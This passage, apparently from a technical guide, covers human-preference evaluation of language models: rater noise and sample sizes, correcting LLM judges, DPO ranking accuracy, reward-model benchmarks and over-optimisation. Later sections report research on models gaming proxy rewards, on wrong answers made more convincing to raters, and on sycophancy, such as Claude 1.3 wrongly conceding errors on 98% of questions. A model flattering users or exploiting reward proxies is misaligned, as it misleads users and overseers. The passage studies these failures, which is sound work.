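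Lee checked the Arena data for this problem and found almost none, but more than 99.9% of the prompts in the well-sampled pairs had only one vote for that pair. The finding therefore doesn't show that repeated votes are harmless in a test that collects them on purpose.

Votes from the same rater are also related, because a person who likes long answers will like them on every prompt. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by simulation. They created two artificial models by sampling from existing datasets that recorded who gave each rating. One model reproduced human ratings faithfully, and the other had a fraction of its ratings scrambled. They then calculated a p-value, the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one.

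DICES is a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. In a simulation with 5,000 of these ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when new raters were drawn for every conversation and 0.045 when the same raters were kept throughout, as in a real study. In a second dataset, raters had labelled social media comments in batches of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant accuracy result from 500 to 2,500. Raters in these datasets labelled single texts and did not choose between answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to win rates. The direction of the effect should carry over, since any test looks more precise than it is when it ignores that the same raters judged many items.

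One remedy is to calculate the standard error by resampling whole raters and whole prompts instead of single votes. A simpler and more cautious option is to treat each person as one observation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) did this with 34 participants, who each made several choices between a personalised response and another one. They chose the personalised response 62% of the time. By the paper's calculation, detecting a rate of roughly 74% with 80% power required about 32 participants, so the paper treated the 62% as descriptive only.

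It is therefore better to have many people each judge a few prompts than to have a few people judge everything. The three raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* made 1,350 judgments on 450 comparisons, which is a good basis for conclusions about new prompts, but any conclusions about new people still rest on a sample of three.

### Disagreement as noise

Two people comparing the same pair of answers often prefer different ones. The simplest explanation is that one of them made a mistake, for example by skimming an answer or clicking the wrong button.

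Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that the new model's answer is the better one in a share w of the pairs. Each vote is wrong with probability e. The new model can then receive a vote because its answer is better and the rater is right, which happens with probability w(1 − e), or because its answer is worse and the rater is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − w)e. Adding the two gives

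observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e)w

The errors pull every win rate towards 50% and shrink the margin by the factor 1 − 2e.

The evaluator can estimate the raters' error rate, e, from how often they agree. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If e is 0.16, they agree 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues measured about this much agreement among InstructGPT's training raters, and Stiennon and colleagues found about the same in a study of machine-written summaries. At this error rate, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 56.8%. The margin over 50% falls from 0.10 to 0.068, and the number of judgments needed rises from 263 to about 570.

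A shortcut for accounting for rater noise is to multiply the required number of judgments by 1/(2A − 1), where A is the agreement rate. At 73% agreement the factor is about 2.2, and at 60% agreement it is 5. An evaluator should apply this factor only when planning from an assumed true win rate. A win rate from a pilot already includes the raters' mistakes, so applying the factor to it would count the noise twice.

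This model makes strong assumptions:

- Every pair has a better answer, and the raters are all trying to find it.
- Every vote has the same chance of being wrong. In reality, raters make more mistakes when the answers are close.
- Mistakes are independent, so one rater's error doesn't make another's more likely.
- Mistakes are equally likely in both directions, whichever model wrote the better answer.

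The last two assumptions matter most. If raters share a weakness that favours one model, the formula gives a low value of e even though the observed win rate may be far from the true one.

If three people judge each pair and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 6.9% of the time when e = 0.16. A true 60% then appears as 58.6%, and the test needs about 353 pairs, or 1,060 judgments, compared with 570 judgments when each pair gets one vote. Majority voting makes sense when suitable prompts are scarce. When raters' time is the main constraint, it is usually better to spend it on new prompts.

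*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from data. For a fixed number of ratings, studies that used one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies that used two ratings on half as many documents. However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items.

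The two findings are easier to reconcile given what each evaluation was trying to measure. A win rate is an average over prompts, and for estimating it, new prompts are always at least as informative as repeated votes. Other measures depend on how people divide over a single item, such as whether a model's predictions match a 60–40 split in opinion, and one vote per item cannot show that split. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, measures that compared whole distributions of ratings tended to work best with 40 to 100 raters per item on DICES and on D3code, a dataset about offensive language. On the social media comments, one rating per item was often enough.

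### Disagreement as a difference between people

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 70% of people prefer the new model's answer in 70% of comparisons, and the other 30% of people prefer it in only 30%. The average win rate is

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58

A test with 500 judgments would probably show the new model winning, with about 58% of judgments in its favor. The result would be the same whether everybody preferred the new model 58% of the time or the population was divided, with three people in ten preferring the old model. In the divided population, replacing the old model would make the product worse for those three in ten, which the 58% figure doesn't show.

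The average also depends on who is on the panel, so panels can produce different win rates without any of them being mistaken. If the larger group makes up 90% of the raters, the win rate is 66%. If the two groups are equally represented, it is 50%, and the evaluator will find no winner.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, explain how careful raters can disagree. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One reply lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third mainly offers reassurance. A rater who puts accuracy first will choose differently from one who puts reassurance first, even though both value accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance. A label that records only the winning answer does not show which aim the rater put first.

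Buyl and colleagues examined two public datasets of safety preferences and concluded that raters often used their discretion arbitrarily. Rater disagreement therefore includes both noise and real differences of opinion, and an evaluator has to find out how much of each there is.

The evaluator can tell these cases apart from records of who cast each vote, but not from the average alone. If everyone shared the same 58% preference and each rater judged 50 pairs, about two thirds of the raters would have personal win rates within 7 points of 58%. In the divided population, personal win rates would cluster around 70% and 30%. The evaluator can also show some raters the same pairs again after a week or two. Careless raters will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. If raters repeat their own choices much more often than they match other people's, the disagreement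 is stable and may reflect taste, priorities or a different reading of the instructions. The evaluator can ask the raters which of these explains their choices.

Disagreement between raters is more useful to evaluators who know which people disagree. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues published the PRISM dataset, which Buyl and colleagues list among the key steps towards models that serve people with different values. It recorded conversations between 1,500 participants from 75 countries and 21 language models, and linked each participant's ratings to their profile. The models are now far out of date, so PRISM is mainly useful as an example of how to collect such data. Its sample was also small for the number of countries it covered. It averaged 20 participants per country, and many countries had fewer because the researchers drew census-representative samples from Britain and the United States.

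Later studies, including HUMAINE, have put more people in each group. In HUMAINE, preferences divided most by age. D3code, one of the datasets that Pandita and colleagues reused, contains ratings by 4,309 people in 21 countries, about 200 per country, but they judged how offensive a text was rather than which of two answers was better.

Comparing two groups takes many more judgments than comparing one win rate with 50%, because the difference between two estimates carries the uncertainty of both. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calculated that distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 57% requires 796 observations in each group for 80% power. Showing that a single win rate of 57% differs from 50% takes about 400 observations at the same power. A study just large enough to find an overall winner is therefore far too small to show that young and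 old raters disagree, and finding no disagreement in such a study is weak evidence that they agree.

Studies with many groups carry the opposite risk of finding differences that don't exist. An evaluator who compares each of 22 groups with the rest at the 5% level should expect about one "significant" difference even if all the groups think alike. To guard against this, the evaluator can name the important groups before the test, recruit enough people in each, and report every group's win rate with its interval. The evaluator can then weight the groups by their share of the intended users to get an overall figure. The developer has to decide whether a 58% average justifies a release that 30% of users will dislike, and the decision may depend on whether those users can keep the old model.

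### Correcting an LLM judge with a few human ratings

An LLM judge can compare thousands of answers cheaply, but its choices may differ systematically from people's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the judge's ratings with human ones. The judge rates answers to a large set of prompts, and both people and the judge rate answers to a small set. The method uses the difference between their ratings on the small set to correct the judge's result on the large one.

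Suppose the judge prefers the new model on 62% of 5,000 prompts. On a separate set of 400 prompts from the same source, the judge prefers it 61% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge was 6 points too generous on the shared prompts, so the evaluator subtracts 6 points from its result on the large set:

62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people choose the same answer. Suppose they agree on 300 of the 400 shared prompts:

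| | Judge prefers new model | Judge prefers old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer new model | 182 | 38 | 220 |
| People prefer old model | 62 | 118 | 180 |
| Total | 244 | 156 | 400 |

The 400 human ratings alone give a win rate of 55% ± 4.9 points. The corrected estimate has a 95% interval of ± 5.0 points, so the 5,000 additional ratings did not narrow the interval. The correction is itself estimated from 400 prompts, and at 75% agreement between the judge and the people, it is about as uncertain as the human win rate. At 90% agreement, the interval would shrink to ± 3.3 points.

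The solution is to give the judge less weight. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, multiply all of the judge's figures by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (judge, large set) + (people, shared set) − λ × (judge, shared set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human ratings. The evaluator chooses the λ that gives the narrowest interval, which is about 0.47 in the example. The estimate is then 55.5% ± 4.3 points, as precise as one from about 516 human ratings. For large samples, the best λ never makes the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone, because a useless judge gets a weight close to zero.

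Results on real data are similar. Boyeau and colleagues took 16,000 comparisons from Arena, pretended they had only a small number of the human votes, and used several LLM judges for the rest. Depending on the judge, the method made the human votes as useful as a set 20% to 35% larger. That is a worthwhile improvement, but an evaluator who needs 731 human judgments would still have to collect at least 540.

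Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is a problem for developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger judge to use.

The method also depends on the shared prompts being a random sample of the same kind of requests as the large set. If people rate only the short, easy prompts, the correction will reflect the judge's bias on those prompts. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals may then be invalid. Because the method corrects the judge towards the raters, any mistake the raters share remains in the result.

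A further complication is that public leaderboards use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability that the site would show that pair. A vote on a pair with a 10% chance of appearing counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 50% chance, so frequently shown pairs don't dominate the ranking. In their simulations, the method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53%. They also proved that if the automatic judge is imperfect, a site must keep collecting human votes on randomly chosen pairs, no matter how many automatic ratings it has.

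*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead starts from the noise formula. It estimates the judge's two error rates from a small set of human labels and uses them to correct a test on the large set. In the table, the judge chose the new model in 182 of the 220 cases where people did (82.7%), and in 62 of the 180 cases where they did not (34.4%). If w is the win rate people would give on the large set, the judge's 62% win rate there should equal 0.344 + (0.827 − 0.344)w, which makes w about 57%. This is close to the other estimates and well within their intervals. The calculation assumes that the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rates on the large set as on the labeled set.

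A new model may have no human ratings on the day it is released. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) estimates its win rate from automatic votes and from the gaps between human and automatic win rates for earlier models. In a test on 280,737 comparisons from Arena, the method produced intervals for 73 models with a median width of 6.7 points. All of them contained the human win rate, although the method guarantees only 90% coverage. But it works only if the gap for the new model resembles the gaps for the earlier ones. Training the new model to score well with the automatic judge would break this assumption, and only new human votes would reveal it.

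## Testing a model on stored preference labels

Collecting new human comparisons costs money every time a developer changes a model. A cheaper test reuses existing labels, so the developer can run it on every version. The developer sets aside some labelled pairs before training, perhaps a tenth of them, and later measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. This percentage is the held-out preference accuracy, and guessing would produce 50%.

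Pairs that share a prompt should all go in either the training set or the test set, because a reward model that has learned from two answers to a question has an advantage in judging a third. Evaluators usually drop tied pairs, which have no preferred answer.

### Scoring the trained model itself

A model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) can take the same test because, as Lambert stresses, DPO fits a reward model implicitly. In symbols, the score it gives an answer, called the implicit reward, is

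r(y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of answering prompt x with exactly the text y, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's. The full formula, which *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives, has another term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels out within a pair.

There are now two ways to score a stored pair. The evaluator can check which answer has the higher implicit reward, or which answer the trained model is more likely to write. The two checks can disagree:

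| Answer | Log-probability before training | Log-probability after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −46 | −42 | 4 |
| Rejected | −43 | −40 | 3 |

The implicit reward is β times the gain, so it ranks the preferred answer higher. But the trained model is still about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, down from about 20 (e³) times before training.

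*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the second check matters more in practice, because a model's answers come from its probabilities, not from the ratio. The researchers applied this check to open models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, and found that most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four models scored between 40% and 42%.

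Part of the explanation lies in the training objective, which also penalises drift from the starting model. Chen and colleagues derived what perfect training would do to a pair if a share s of raters preferred the first answer:

π(preferred) / π(rejected) = π₀(preferred) / π₀(rejected) × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

In the example, the starting ratio is e⁻³. Perfect training reverses the order only if more than 57% of raters prefer the first answer when β = 0.1, or more than 82% when β = 0.5. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats this reversal as a hidden assumption in the derivation of DPO, one that fails when the starting model favours the rejected answer strongly enough. But the formula applies to reinforcement learning too, so a pair can stay unreversed because the penalty kept the model close to its starting point, as intended.

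Real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of even this ideal on AlpacaFarm. When Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO and stopped at the lowest loss on held-out pairs, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly.

A score of 40% doesn't show that a model favours bad answers, because each additional word lowers an answer's probability and preferred answers are usually longer. After correction for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%. A log-probability of −42 is also a probability of less than one in a quintillion, so the model in the example would almost never write either answer, and which one it ranks higher is weak evidence of what it does write. Chen and colleagues do not recommend the ranking as a measure of quality.

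Their most useful result for an evaluator comes from tracking one model through DPO training and measuring its win rate on 500 responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on. Later, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving. A developer who checked only the stored pairs would have kept training after the win rate peaked.

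Other studies have tested the implicit reward, which tends to predict new labels less well than an ordinary reward model does. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that it was less accurate on held-out pairs across three model sizes and four random seeds. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the two fit their training data about equally well, but on five sets of unfamiliar data the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at worst. On *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model got 55.4% of pairs right and the strongest ordinary reward model listed beside it got 70.0%, though these two also differ in their training data.

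A low score of this kind is weak evidence against the trained model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats the weakness of implicit rewards as a separate question from whether DPO produces worse assistants than reinforcement learning. Users never see the implicit reward, which matters most to developers who want to reuse it to label more data.

### Answers that nobody has rated

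Stored labels cover only answers that raters have already seen. The more training changes what the model writes, the less informative those labels are about its current answers.

The implicit reward can rank a pair correctly even when training has made both answers less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer from −46 to −47 and that of the rejected answer from −43 to −50. The changes are −1 and −7, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, and the trained model's log-probabilities now do too. But the probability that both answers lost has gone to other answers, which may be better or worse than either. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

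An ordinary reward model has the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates it with an artificial task in which the true reward is known at every point. The reward model was accurate on the starting model's outputs but quickly lost accuracy as training moved the outputs away from them. The true reward rose, then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples resembling the current outputs restored its accuracy on outputs like these. Held-out pairs from the original collection would not have shown these changes, because they come from the region where the reward model was still accurate.

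A developer can fix the test by having raters compare the current model's answers, but the test then becomes a new human comparison, with the usual costs.

### Why the score has a ceiling

Raters make mistakes, and a reward model that always picked the better answer would disagree with every mistaken label. At the 16% error rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's raters, it would score 84%. By the same noise formula, a reward model that picks the better answer 90% of the time scores 77%, and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 70%. Label noise therefore lowers the scores of both good and mediocre reward models and narrows the gap between them.

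The 84% ceiling is higher than these raters' 73% agreement rate because either of two raters can make a mistake, whereas a perfect reward model loses points only for one rater's mistakes. A reward model can also exceed 84% if the raters' mistakes are predictable, so a very high score is not always a good sign. For example, if raters are regularly swayed by a confident tone, a reward model that has learned the same bias will match their labels more often than a perfect one would.

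Label noise can be large when answers are close in quality. In one simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, so even the model that generated them would have agreed with only 66.4% of them.

The highest agreement a judge could reach with real human votes is often unknown. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic judges on 16,038 votes from the public Arena website. The best was a group of LLM judges, which matched the human choice 68.6% of the time. That could be close to the best possible or far from it, because each pair had only one vote and finding the limit would take several votes on the same pairs.

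### Do stored-label scores predict a better model?

A reward model is useful if training with it produces a better language model. Frick and colleagues tested this link directly for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model generated 16 answers. The answer that each reward model ranked highest became its "chosen" answer, and the one at a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine reward models, became its "rejected" answer. They then trained the nine copies on these pairs with DPO, so the copies differed only in which reward model had supplied the labels.

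The researchers put the copies on Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The best copy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 56% on the usual scale for such ratings. The untrained model was rated 1178. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement, although all nine were well regarded.

Frick and colleagues then looked for stored-label scores that could have predicted the ranking:

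- Accuracy on single pairs of Arena answers predicted it best. Scores from the categories where a reward model did worst predicted it better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that training can exploit any weak area.
- Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, on mathematics, coding and other problems that a program can check, also predicted the ranking, but less well.
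- How well a reward model ordered 20 language models from best to worst had a correlation near zero with the outcome.
- Scores on RewardBench, then the best-known benchmark of this kind, had a negative correlation.

It is not very surprising that the third measure is useless, because errors on single pairs can average out over thousands of comparisons. One LLM judge in the study matched only 65.7% of votes and still ordered the 20 models almost perfectly. An evaluator can rely on this averaging to build a leaderboard, but it doesn't help DPO, which learns from each pair separately.

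Nine reward models are very few for such conclusions. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, but the 95% interval around it runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The true figure is probably lower than 0.77, because that was the best result among many metrics. The votes used to test the reward models also came from the same website as the votes on the trained models, which favours the human-preference measure. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, such as length and formatting, that measure's correlations fell slightly, while the correctness measure's did not change. The negative result for RewardBench is limited because the researchers had picked reward models that did well on it, and a test that fails to rank the best candidates may still weed out the worst.

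*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The team also tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With 16 answers per prompt, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills.

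Benchmark scores were much more weakly linked to results in reinforcement learning, where the team tested 17 reward models. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, provided they suited the model being trained. Results dropped sharply when a reward model had been built on a different base model or had learned from different prompts, and some of the highest scorers brought no improvement. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a leading reward model's recipe rather than use the model itself.

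*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared ordinary accuracy with versions that account for how much harm an error would do in training. These versions usually predicted the language model's improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The study measured improvement with another reward model's score, so its results are weak evidence of how people would react. Together with RewardBench 2, though, they suggest using stored-label accuracy to reject poor reward models and fresh comparisons to choose among the rest.

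### Over-optimisation

Even an accurate reward model can lead to over-optimisation if training goes on too long, where the training score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Measuring this with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments, since they would have to judge every version of the model separately.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a language model against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

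To measure how far the language model had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

- best-of-n sampling: R = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

where R is the gain over the starting model. The constants a and b, which Gao and colleagues call α and β, have different values in the two formulas and are unrelated to the β in DPO. The first describes the initial gain and the second how strongly over-optimisation eats into it.

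For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The divergence follows from the number of answers, as log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes early, and the decline is easy to miss. In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at a distance of d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

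Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found that larger proxies had a smaller b and that more labels helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies were hardly better than chance. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

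Random error in the proxy explains why the gold score lags behind. Picking the highest-scoring answer partly means picking one whose score is too high by chance. If errors vary as much as real quality does and both follow a bell curve, only half of each gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. Random error alone would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy still scores longer answers higher when the extra length no longer helps.

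A rising reward-model score therefore does not prove that the model has improved. An evaluator can check for improvement by saving several versions during training and comparing each with the starting model on a measure that training did not use, such as fresh human votes. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so neighbouring versions will be hard to tell apart, and it makes sense to space them widely. Collecting new labels during training should also help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the gold score by b × d × log k, but they did not test this prediction.

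DPO also over-optimises, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

In a September 2026 study, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and tested how much the number of labels matters. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and their training sets contain 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. A plain logarithm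 fits the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowdown. The theory behind the √(log M) curve also implies that developers should let a model drift further from its starting point only as log M grows.

The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, because random mistakes largely average out in training. But Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences, and they reweighted or selected a fixed model's answers instead of training it further.

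Both studies also treat the gold model as right by definition, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The curves therefore show only the damage from predicting the labels imperfectly. Human raters can also make choices that differ from what they actually want. A proxy that predicted those choices perfectly would remove the decline in these graphs but still train the model to repeat the raters' mistakes.

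## When raters prefer the worse answer

Ziegler and colleagues, who warned against testing a model with the raters who trained it, found that most of their own raters seemed to make the same mistake. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries of each text, and the team trained each model on 60,000 of these choices.

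The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The contractors still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the models' summaries, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news.

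This preference was partly sensible. The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries were accurate. Only 8 and 19 were accurate for models trained to imitate human-written summaries, because those models often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. But Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy explained why copies also beat the human-written summaries. They suspected some contractors treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, since spotting a copied sentence is much faster than checking a paraphrase. The team failed to notice this habit and correct it during training.

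Agreement rates hinted at the problem. On these four-way choices, two researchers picked the same summary about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a contractor agreed on Reddit summaries only 46% of the time. Guessing would produce 25% agreement. These figures don't prove that the contractors had a different standard, because careless contractors with the same standard would also have disagreed more. If all wrong choices were random, these rates would mean that researchers found the best summary 76% of the time and contractors 56%.

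Careless rating would have pulled the win rates towards 50%, but they reached 96%, so most contractors must have been applying the same standard.

When raters share a tendency to make the same mistake, asking more of them about each pair can make the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority of five raters chooses it 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 chooses it about 98% of the time.

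### The arithmetic of false approval

When answers are either right or wrong, an evaluator can measure how often raters are fooled. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. If c is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters accept, and f the false approval rate, then

total approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters accept 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Total approval is 0.45 + 0.20, or 65%. Training could raise it to 75% in two very different ways:

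| | Answers that are right | False approval rate | Total approval | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 65% | 31% |
| After training, if wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| After training, if more answers become right | 70% | 40% | 75% | 16% |

An evaluator who knows only the total approval cannot tell whether the model has become much more accurate or whether a larger share of the answers people accept are wrong, which would make the model more dangerous to rely on.

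### Confident tone, length and formatting

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of a confident tone. They gave five models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure, and crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
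|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as many in authoritative ones. The researchers knew what they were testing. They also checked only about 60 answers per tone, so each of their figures is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points. These limits make it unclear whether the authoritative answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones. But for both of these tones, the gap between the researchers and the crowd is too large to be chance.

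Inattention alone doesn't explain the crowd workers' ratings. In a related test by the same team, they gave the lower rating more than 97% of the time to an answer that belonged to a different question. But they had little time to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, as the instructions required. The job paid 60p per pair of answers and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

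Factual errors also had little effect on the scores other crowd workers gave for the overall quality of answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most. Confidence and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more confident because they are good.

Longer answers scored higher too, up to the point where they began to repeat themselves. This preference is harder to call a mistake, because a longer answer often contains more information. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These figures alone do not show that anybody preferred a wrong answer, since all the preferred ChatGPT answers could have come from the 48% without errors.

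Formatting probably has a similar effect, because headings and bullet points make an answer look well organised before anyone has read it.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when doing so makes an answer less accurate or advice worse. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but researchers had measured it earlier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

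Newer models are sycophantic too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which users stated a wrong belief, such as "I believe the answer is X". Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average. The paper also reports that people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so asking users whether a model is biased is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

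To find out whether raters reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, though being truthful also helped.

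No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. That effect is small for a single pair but large when two models are closely matched. If a model agreed more than its otherwise equal rival in every pair and gained 6 points each time, it would win 56% of comparisons. If it agreed more in only one pair out of five, it would win about 51%.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote or collected 266 common misconceptions and asked five crowd workers about each. The workers, who had no internet access, chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that argued persuasively that the user was right. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers suggest that one possible remedy is to combine more people's choices. With majority voting, this works only on questions where most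 individual raters would choose the truth.

On the same test, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for detail rather than agreement. To test whether raters value truth, evaluators should compare equally detailed answers.

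The sycophantic answers in this test were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts.

Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an LLM judge first decide whether the user's claim was valid and then grade how far each answer agreed with it. The judge's verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. The researchers applied the judge to HH-RLHF, Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

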